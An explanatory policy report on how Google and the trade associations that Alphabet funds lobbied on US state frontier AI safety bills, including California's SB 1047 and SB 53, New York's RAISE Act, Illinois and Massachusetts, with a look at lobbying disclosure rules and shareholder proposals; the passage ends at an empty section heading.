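# Google and Alphabet-funded trade associations on state frontier AI bills

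## What the state bills regulate and how companies lobby on them

A frontier AI bill would regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, specifically to reduce the risk of those models causing dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Legislators in several US states have written such bills since 2024, and in 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws. Google, which builds the Gemini models, is one of the companies the sponsors had in mind. Google advocates directly when it makes statements or filings on a bill in its own name, and indirectly through trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their shared interests. Google's parent company, Alphabet, belongs to several.

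Most state AI laws regulate particular uses of AI rather than frontier developers. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* mentions a California law against digital replicas of dead people, and ZwillGen, a law firm, lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions as other targets of state bills. A law on hiring software applies to any employer who sorts applicants with it, however small the firm and whoever trained the model, while a frontier bill applies to the developer, whatever customers later do with the model. Frontier bills don't cover ordinary harms such as a faked video or an unfair rejection. The two kinds of bill can use similar terms, which can mislead. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a California chatbot bill that requires independent audits, but the auditors would check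 child safety, so a company's position on such a bill is poor evidence of its position on frontier bills.

### The common template

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. California's SB 53 took effect first and served as a model for Illinois.

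Whether a law covers a model depends first on the computing power used to train it. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the laws would cover more models each year without amendment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics of SB 1047, California's earlier and tougher bill, argued that its threshold might catch routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53 keeps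 the same threshold and requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Google's total therefore includes the revenue of the whole Alphabet group. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but large ones have heavier duties.

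SB 53's heaviest requirement is the published safety framework. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a document on how it handles catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company watches for, its mitigations, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and risks from its own internal use. The law requires the company to follow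 its own safety standard rather than one set by the state. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so for a company like Google the main change is that breaking the framework, or making misleading statements about it, becomes a violation.

The states set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. New York also allows 72 hours, according to the comparison of state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS.

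The template varies most between states on whistleblower protection, and published analyses disagree about whether New York's law includes any. Crowell & Moring lists it among the duties common to all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine and CSIS report that New York's law has none, and they are more likely to be right because they compared the laws provision by provision. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

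Only Illinois requires a yearly third-party audit of whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts proposal would go further, requiring independent reviews of the models' dangers at least every 120 days. Penalties are modest. In New York and Illinois they run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that barely qualifies as "large," $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, and for Alphabet it is negligible. None of the three laws lets private citizens sue over a breach of these safety duties. All three let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one.

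### Six proposals and their outcomes

The table lists the five state bills and the federal moratorium, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for several years. The dates for each stage of SB 53 come from Plural Policy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Massachusetts dates come from Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

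| Proposal | Key dates | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it | CSIS |
| Federal moratorium | Mid-2025 | Congress dropped it | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | Governor Hochul signed it, December 2025 | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Passed Senate 28 May 2025, Assembly 12 September | Governor Newsom signed it, 29 September 2025 | Plural Policy |
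| Illinois SB 315 | Passed both chambers May 2026 | Governor Pritzker signed it, 6 July 2026 | Crowell & Moring |
| Massachusetts Senate No. 3228 | Passed Senate 24 July 2026 | Pending: in conference committee since 30 July; session ends 5 January 2027 | Mendelsohn |

### What each kind of advocacy proves

A letter to legislators is usually the most informative document a company produces about a bill, because it gives a name, a date, reasons and often the changes the company wants. In California, lobbyists submit these letters through an online portal that only legislators and their staff can read. The letters are public records, and staff release them on request, one bill at a time, in a legislature that handles more than 2,000 bills a year, as CalMatters (2026), a California news organisation, reported in March. When its reporters asked the Assembly for all the letters from 1 January to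 10 February, they got them in May, after many of the bills had advanced, changed heavily or died. CalMatters (2026) found that at least ten other state legislatures post their letters online, but two bills to do so in California never had a hearing. Failing to find a Google letter on a California bill is therefore weak evidence that Google never sent one.

Most people learn about the letters second-hand, from the analyses that legislative staff write for each bill. These analyses name supporters and opponents and record their registered positions. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 459 (Allen)* (2021), an analysis of a bill on lobbying disclosure, uses the standard labels: support, oppose, support if amended, oppose unless amended, and three kinds of neutral position. "Oppose unless amended" means that an organisation opposes the bill as written but would drop its opposition if stated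 changes were made. The organisation may want one definition tightened or the core of the bill removed, and only the letter shows which. Each position also applies to a particular version of the bill, so one registered in April may reveal little about an organisation's view of a text that legislators rewrote in August. Jerry Hill, a former state senator, also complained to CalMatters that some of the analyses were slanted.

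Testimony is public and attributable, and committee members can press witnesses on it. But California legislators often pass bills after only a few minutes of debate and public comment, which gives a company time to state its position but little of its reasoning.

A company that employs lobbyists in California must file a quarterly report, signed under penalty of perjury, listing the bills it tried to influence and the money it spent. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the state's official guide, tells filers to leave out bills they were only monitoring. A listing therefore shows that someone contacted an official about the bill on the company's behalf, or had instructions to, but not which side the company was on. In the manual's sample form, a lobbying firm reports two invented clients, one paying $9,000 and the other $10,000, and both list a bill called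 AB268. A reader couldn't tell from the form whether the clients were allies or opponents on the bill, or how much of either payment went toward lobbying on it. SB 459 was intended to make filers state their position.

Reports for July to September are also not due until 31 October, and the sponsor of SB 459 complained that by then the legislature has voted and the governor has decided. This was true of both of California's frontier bills, as Newsom vetoed one in September 2024 and signed the other on 29 September 2025. Reports are also harder to interpret when a bill covers many subjects. The Massachusetts AI provisions are part of an economic development bill that runs to 337 pages in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* (2026), so a record of lobbying on that bill would not, on its own, show any interest in AI.

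Under California's lobbying rules, an employee who speaks to an official as a subject-matter expert, accompanied by the employer's registered lobbyist, is not engaging in "direct communication". The Fair Political Practices Commission extends this exception to members of a genuine trade association. An engineer from a member company could therefore apparently brief a senator with the association's lobbyist without the meeting counting as the company's own lobbying.

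Public statements are easy to find, and a company chooses when to make them. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the House passed it, by 110 votes to 0 according to Governing, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three states' laws. The endorsement may well be sincere, but a statement like this shows the position a company wants the public to see and doesn't disclose any amendments it sought beforehand.

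Private meetings leave the least evidence of lobbying. "There's a lot of influencing that happens in the shadows," former California senator Steve Glazer told CalMatters, distinguishing it from what lobbyists put in letters. Sometimes a reporter finds out. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* made public a split between Anthropic and Google over the Massachusetts proposal. Otherwise, the evidence is a change in the bill's text that no one has publicly requested.

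An association's letter shows what the association wanted, but outsiders usually can't see how its members arrived at that position. Google may have drafted the letter, gone along with it, objected and lost, or ignored it. Alphabet's membership and funding show that it helped pay for the advocacy and so bears real responsibility for it, but not that it agreed with every sentence. California requires a "lobbying coalition" to disclose what each member paid. According to Capitol Weekly, the term means ten or more persons who form a group primarily to influence legislative or administrative action and share the cost of a lobbyist, so it may well exclude a standing trade association that has other business.

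### Committee, floor and governor

Bills are easiest to change in committee, where objections tend to be specific. In Illinois, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade association, told a committee on 20 May 2026 that the audit requirement would force private actors into "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators then clarified who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The Daily Herald attributes the clarifications to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Because several parties usually want the same amendment, an amendment that follows testimony isn't proof that the testimony caused it.

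Once a bill reaches the floor, the whole chamber votes, and lobbyists try to influence both the vote and late changes to the bill. Those changes can be large. According to CSIS, legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and had removed it by the final text in September. If the two chambers pass different versions, a small conference committee may settle the text, as six Massachusetts legislators have been trying to do since July.

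Once the legislature passes a bill, lobbying shifts to the governor. Opponents can send a veto request, a letter asking the governor to reject the bill, or press for changes as a condition of signing. California counts this as lobbying because its definition of "legislative action" includes the governor's approval or veto. The governor's decision can take months, as it did in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Hochul signed it in December. On 14 October, while the bill awaited her decision, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade association, published *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025).

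The patchwork argument recurs at every stage: differing state rules raise costs and slow development, so AI regulation should be federal. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler made a similar argument to Ryan about the Massachusetts proposal, saying that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion", but OpenAI's preferred remedy in that case was for states to follow the Illinois law.

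## The trade associations Alphabet belongs to and funds

Google funds most of the trade associations that lobby on technology in the states. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), a list the company updates every year, includes NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, Tech:NYC, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). It doesn't include INCOMPAS, which represents internet and telecoms companies that compete with the big carriers, or the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents business software makers.

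Google publishes the list itself, so it is good evidence that Google funds the groups named. It is weaker evidence that Google doesn't fund other groups, because it covers only organisations that get the "most substantial contributions" from one team, US Government Affairs and Public Policy, and gives no minimum amount. Google could be paying INCOMPAS or the BSA a smaller sum, or paying from another department's budget. Still, the list gives no grounds for calling Google a member of either, so a letter from one of them shouldn't count as advocacy that Google paid for.

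The list includes more than 350 organisations. Many have nothing to do with lobbying for the technology industry, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Conference of State Legislatures, several universities and a branch of the YWCA. CSIS and the Carnegie Endowment, which have both published analyses of state AI bills, are also on the list. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) gives eight signatories to an August 2024 letter urging Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, and six of them are on the list.

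### The national technology associations

NetChoice started as a coalition of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. NetChoice's *About Us* gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". It both lobbies states and sues them. It has challenged Maryland's digital tax and, together with CCIA, Florida's and Texas's content moderation laws. Legislators therefore have some reason to expect a lawsuit if they pass a bill that NetChoice opposes. Cleland (2026), NetChoice's general counsel, named Google, Amazon and Meta among its members in a court declaration for its suit over another California law, SB 976.

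CCIA, founded in 1972, campaigns for what it calls open markets, open systems and open networks. It lobbies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and runs a litigation centre, a research centre and a State Policy Center. Google has a seat on its board. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists Google's Rachel Wolbers alongside Apple's Jennifer Kuhn and Amazon's Daniel O'Connor, who is vice chairman.

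TechNet calls itself the voice of the innovation economy, and its members include venture capital and finance firms as well as technology companies. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier on lobbying against a federal child safety bill, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members in January 2022. It also quotes TechNet's 2021 list of its offices, which included Albany, Boston, Chicago and Sacramento. TechNet therefore already had offices in all four states that took up frontier AI bills years later.

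TechNet lists Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, on its Executive Council, along with Amazon's David Zapolsky. Walker also oversees Google's own lobbying. According to Google's *Transparency* page, the head of the public policy team works directly with Walker, who reports to the chief executive. TechNet's Ninia Linero testified against the Illinois audit requirement in May 2026, but Walker's seat on the council doesn't mean he approved the testimony or knew about it.

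Chamber of Progress is the youngest of the four. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reports that Adam Kovacevich, who had led Google's policy and external affairs team, launched it in March 2021 as a centre-left group. Its first partners included Google, Amazon, Facebook, and Alphabet's Waymo and Wing. Its funders have since changed. A press report that Currier quotes on a copyright blog describes Meta, Google and the image generator Midjourney as "past or current" backers, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm a16z as current ones.

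Amazon belongs to all four groups, as Google does, and Meta has belonged to at least three. A letter from any of these groups therefore comes from a body funded by several AI developers, whose interests on a given bill may differ.

### State and regional groups

CalChamber represents California employers in every industry, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group represents employers in its region, and Tech:NYC represents New York's technology companies. Google also funds general business groups in the other states with frontier bills, including the Business Council of New York State, the Partnership for New York City, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, Associated Industries of Massachusetts and the Massachusetts Business Roundtable. Most members of a statewide chamber aren't technology companies, so Google probably has less influence there than in CCIA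 or TechNet.

These groups can still matter a lot to Google. AB 566, a California privacy bill, dealt with settings in web browsers, and Google makes the most widely used browser. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that the company orchestrated opposition behind the scenes without officially opposing the bill. CalChamber called the bill an onerous mandate in an opposition letter, and its lobbyist told lawmakers that browsers already competed to offer privacy controls. CalChamber may well have had its own reasons. But someone who looked only for a letter from Google would have concluded that Google had no objection.

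| Association | Whom it represents | On Google's 2025 list? | Other evidence of Google's membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | Online businesses | Yes | Court declaration (Cleland) |
| CCIA | Technology and communications companies | Yes | Seat on the board (CCIA) |
| TechNet | Technology companies and investors | Yes | Seat on the Executive Council (TechNet) |
| Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, from a centre-left position | Yes | Launch partner in 2021 (Axios) |
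| SIIA | Software and information companies | Yes | – |
| Tech:NYC | New York technology companies | Yes | – |
| CalChamber | California employers | Yes | – |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Silicon Valley employers | Yes | – |
| INCOMPAS | Competitive internet and telecoms companies | No | – |
| BSA | Business software companies | No | – |

### What Alphabet discloses about the payments

Alphabet's list names the organisations but not the amounts they receive, so a reader can't tell whether TechNet gets more than the YWCA. It also doesn't separate membership dues from sponsorships and grants, or show what share of each payment went to lobbying or which bills the recipient lobbied on. The list covers only one team at Google, so it might omit payments from Waymo.

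Alphabet probably has some of the missing figures. Under federal tax law, companies can't deduct the part of their trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The association generally has to tell its members how much that is or pay a tax on it. Associations' tax returns are public and show their total revenue, but the public copies don't show what each member paid.

Google says on its transparency page, last updated in February 2026, that it respects the independence of the groups it supports, and that working with one doesn't mean endorsing its "entire agenda". That statement would still be true if Google agreed with nearly all of CCIA's positions, including everything CCIA has written about AI.

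Google also forbids associations to use its money for "political expenditures". It sends them a letter about this with every payment, checks compliance in an annual review of its memberships and reserves the right to stop paying. The ban almost certainly covers only election spending, not lobbying, because the page treats the two as separate subjects and TechNet could hardly accept dues that it wasn't allowed to spend on influencing policy.

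A board committee made up entirely of independent directors reviews the company's political spending and, once a year, its policy team's lobbying. The page describes no comparison of associations' positions with Google's own, but Google has described one for climate policy. Its *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) says the company assesses whether its participation in trade associations fits the goals of the Paris Agreement and engages with the groups to encourage alignment. LobbyMap, which tracks corporate lobbying on climate, still faults Google for listing its memberships without the groups' climate positions. But the climate assessment shows that Google thinks it can notice when an association diverges from its views and try to address it.

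Google's direct lobbying figures may also be incomplete. Campaign for Accountability's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* (2025) announced a report by the group's Tech Transparency Project that found Google had used an obscure legal strategy to keep its executives' lobbying out of its federal disclosures. The finding concerns federal filings, and state rules differ.

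### Shareholder proposals

Alphabet's latest annual meeting, on 5 June 2026, had no proposal on lobbying disclosure. All ten shareholder proposals, including several on AI, failed, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The two most recent proposals to deal with lobbying through associations came in 2024 and 2025.

The 2024 proposal, published by the investor coalition ICCR (2024), requested a yearly report on Alphabet's payments for direct and indirect lobbying at the federal, state and local levels, including each amount and recipient. The sponsors noted that Alphabet had lobbied in at least 39 states in 2022 and had listed 368 organisations for that year without saying what it paid them. They worried mainly that Alphabet might be funding lobbying against its own stated views. They gave the example of the Business Roundtable, which lobbied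 against the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate law, although Alphabet says it believes in addressing climate change. They also noted that Alphabet doesn't belong to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that circulates model bills to state legislators, but that NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sit on one of that group's advisory councils.

Alphabet's board recommended voting against the stockholder proposals on the 2024 ballot (*Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, 2024). The lobbying proposal failed on 7 June 2024, according to Futu.

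The 2025 proposal asked the board to report on whether Alphabet's lobbying, "both direct and indirect", was consistent with its child safety commitments, and to cover the positions of its trade associations as well as its own. In Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the board replied that Google had already published a framework for legislation to protect children and teenagers online, and that the requested report would largely duplicate it. The board added that Alphabet was public about the laws it supported and had been clear about its concerns with others. The reply doesn't mention trade associations, although the proposal asked about them. Google's framework sets out only its own preferences, so it can't show whether NetChoice or CCIA lobbied for something different.

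Shareholders cast about 655 million votes for the proposal and 11.8 billion against, according to the filing reproduced by Equibles. That is 5.25 percent in favour, according to PRI's *Child Safety Lobbying Report at Google Inc. (Alphabet, Inc.)*. An earlier request for a report on whether Alphabet's direct and indirect lobbying fitted its climate goals received 14.19 percent support, according to PRI's *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying*.

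These percentages understate support among outside investors. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and insiders hold almost all of them. At the 2026 meeting, Class B shares accounted for 58.9 percent of the voting power. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together controlled 52.7 percent of the total, so no proposal can pass if both oppose it. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class. But if every Class B share voted against the 2025 proposal, and there were about as many of them as in 2026, then roughly 16 percent of the remaining votes were in favour. At that level of support, the proposal would have failed by a wide margin even without the founders' votes.

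### How associations reach their positions

An association's board usually hires the chief executive and sets priorities. Committees of members work on particular subjects, and staff write most of the letters. Google also funds the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's *Our Mission*, a page about its technology centre, describes working groups, including one on AI, that meet regularly and develop strategies to advance the group's goals. A company with a large AI policy team can send someone to every such meeting, so an association's positions on frontier AI may reflect the views of the few members who build frontier models more than those of the membership as a whole.

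An association's voting rule affects what its letters show about Google's position. If each major member has a veto, a letter against a bill suggests that Google was at least willing to allow it, and silence may mean that the members disagreed. If a majority decides, the association could send the letter over Google's objection. CCIA's board page lists the directors but doesn't say how they vote. NetChoice's page names only one director, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

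Kovacevich told Brunswick Review (2022) that company representatives were basically running several of the trade associations he had been part of, and that these had "devolved into companies vetoing each other back and forth", becoming less effective over time. He didn't name the associations. He was explaining why his own group was better, so he had a reason to make the others look bad, but he had seen such associations from the inside as a Google executive.

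### Chamber of Progress and its corporate partners

Kovacevich set up Chamber of Progress without a board of member companies. The group says in its press releases that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions", that it doesn't speak for individual partners, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree. This statement appears at the end of the August 2024 release urging Newsom to veto SB 1047 and in the group's National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*. Kovacevich made the same point at the launch, according to MediaPost's *Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*.

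Critics argue that the group's funding and its founder's background matter more than its voting arrangements, which they mostly don't dispute. The Washington Times (2021) reported that left- and right-wing opponents of the big technology companies saw the group as a new guise for the industry's lobbying. Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley's Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* called Kovacevich a long-term Google hack and the group's progressive politics a facade. In an article the month after the launch, the magazine Mother Jones claimed that the group would back parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off regulation of technology companies.

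A company without a vote on Chamber of Progress's positions can still influence them. It can decline to renew its funding, and staff who know who pays them don't need instructions to avoid upsetting a major partner. Kovacevich also chose partners whose interests already overlapped with the positions he meant to take, so open conflict may be rare. But the group can take a strong position without waiting for every partner to agree, which was one of his reasons for founding it. A harsh letter from Chamber of Progress is therefore weaker evidence of what Google thinks than the same letter from an association whose members had to approve it. The disclaimer would be more convincing if the group could name a bill on which it had opposed one of its largest funders over something that funder cared about.

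## Google's own objections to California's SB 1047

Google registered its own position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 with the California legislature. It told lawmakers in a letter that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (August 2024). State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It was the first state frontier AI bill, and it required more of developers than the laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted. Legislators rewrote it in June and again in August, so an objection that was accurate in early June could be out of date by the end of the summer.

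### Which models the bill covered

The most detailed public account of the bill is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June that includes the committee's own amendments. That version defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would have applied to no model then in existence.

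Later laws kept the 10^26 figure but replaced the cost test with a test of the company's revenue. The committee noticed that as computing gets cheaper, a model above 10^26 operations could cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill, and that only the legislature could fix this. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

The bill's rules on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, were a bigger problem. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model and was responsible for it. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible for what the fine-tuned copy could do, as long as it had released the original model. The privacy committee doubted that any developer could guarantee what such a copy would do. It cited leaked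 figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million. A customer could therefore alter a model substantially while staying far below the threshold, and the original developer would still be responsible.

### Duties before training and before release

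The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model commits autonomously, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, and build the means to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, identify tests that would justify the assurance, and describe when the developer would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review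 the protocol every year, send the state a copy, and send any changes within ten business days.

After training, and before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, add reasonable safeguards and make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer couldn't use the model commercially or release it. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it contain no such ban. A developer that released a model had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

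Under the bill, developers wouldn't have needed the state's approval to train a model, but from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing one. This requirement is closer to a licence than the privacy committee suggested when it insisted that the bill didn't create a licensing regime.

The shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch, covered the training of a model, the model itself and any derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model, and the capability didn't have to work on copies that other people had downloaded.

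Google would also have had duties as a seller of cloud computing. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, ask about its business purpose, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. It set the threshold for a cluster at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a rate that would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Cloud operators and developers selling access to covered models would have had to publish uniform prices. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended partly as an alternative to the few large companies that sell cloud services, including Google.

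### Oversight and penalties

The June version gave oversight to a new Frontier Model Division within the state's Government Operations Agency, with a five-member board supervising the division. The governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would choose one. The division would review developers' certifications, accredit auditors, issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. From 2027 it could also change the computing thresholds that determined which models the law covered, but not the $100 million cost test.

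Only the attorney general could enforce the developers' duties. If a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could order a shutdown, deletion of the model and its weights, or damages for the people affected. The attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and then $30 million, ten times those in the New York and Illinois laws. Courts could also look past corporate structure if a company had arranged its affiliates to avoid liability.

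### What changed between June and August

Wiener was amending the bill well before the summer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analyses the 20 March version, in which the guidance relevant to developers included safety practices "commonly or generally recognized" by experts in academia or the nonprofit sector. A developer would have had trouble knowing which practices qualified. The June version referred instead to guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency) and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

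The June amendments made the bill clearer and, on balance, stricter. The biggest change removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber called this a catch-22, since a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The privacy committee also found the exemption confusing, but it responded by abolishing it and applying the duties to every covered model.

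Other June changes closed loopholes. The earlier text excluded computing clusters from the definition of "developer", and the committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. Google, which runs its own data centres, might have been able to argue that it was exempt too. The earlier text also exempted copies of a model without saying who had to own them, so a developer could have copied its own model to different hardware and claimed the exemption. Developers had been told to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. After consulting a dictionary, the committee decided that this arguably required only an effort, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. It also made third-party audits mandatory, whereas the earlier version provided only for optional accreditation of auditors.

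One June amendment replaced an exclusion for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The committee worried that this exclusion might cover a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead. The new wording excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible. The committee admitted that this was imperfect too, partly because the information might have come from another advanced AI model.

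The August amendments mostly moved the bill closer to what the companies wanted. On 15 August, Wiener responded to industry advice by removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. The table compares the version that left the committee in June with the final bill.

| Provision | June version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for preventing critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
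| When a fine-tuned model counts as new | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Only if fine-tuning costs more than $10 million |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
| Third-party audits | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2026 |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
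| CalCompute | In the Department of Technology | Associated with the University of California |

The final bill was generally looser, but it brought audits forward by two years. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9.

Several of the August changes match requests in Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter of 23 July. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked legislators to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, drop references to perjury and set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Some of its other requests failed. For instance, it wanted the clause on harms of comparable severity removed, but the final bill kept it. Other companies had complained about some of the same provisions.

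### Google's letter and registered position

Six associations that Google funds are registered as opponents in the privacy committee's June analysis: CalChamber, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, SIIA and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Google itself isn't listed as a supporter or an opponent, so it probably registered its position after the committee had compiled its list. The Markup quoted the letter shortly before the August amendments, so Google was most likely responding to the June version or something close to it.

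Google's position, "oppose unless amended", was tougher than some rivals' positions. Meta registered "concerns", and Anthropic registered "support if amended", which committed it only to withholding support if the bill didn't change.

The Markup describes Google's letter as lengthy but quotes only the warning about California, which doesn't identify the changes Google wanted. Even Anthropic, which supported the bill's aims, requested far-reaching changes. In its letter, it asked to leave the content of safety protocols to the companies and to limit most enforcement to cases where a catastrophe had already happened.

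Google's warning about California is hard to test because it compares the state with jurisdictions left unnamed in the quoted remarks. No other US state had a law of this kind in 2024, so SB 1047 would almost certainly have made California the most demanding state for frontier developers. The release ban, the deletion of model weights and penalties tied to development costs were serious legal risks, even for Google.

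The worldwide comparison is weaker. The European Union's AI Act sets a comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so SB 1047 would have been more lenient, at least in the number of models it covered. The privacy committee also argued that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But the committee had just finished strengthening the bill, so it was hardly a neutral judge of the burden.

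The warning also does not explain why a company would move its AI development elsewhere. A developer that moved its researchers to Texas would have had the same duties as long as it did business in California. To avoid the law, it would have had to give up its Californian customers, which would be an extraordinary step for Google. The bill could still have discouraged or delayed the release of new models in the state, so the warning is more plausible about deployment than about development.

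Wiener had heard similar warnings before. He told an audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that technology companies had threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law. "We passed it. That did not happen," he said, according to The Markup. The precedent is useful, but a privacy law doesn't forbid a company to release its main product, and a company that stays may still cut back. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener argued to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, that promoting innovation and protecting public safety were complementary goals.

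Senator Wiener's most pointed reply went to OpenAI, which came out against the bill in August. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from his office, said that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any particular provision. The one sentence quoted from Google's letter doesn't either, but it would be unfair to judge a long letter by that alone.

### The objections compared with the text

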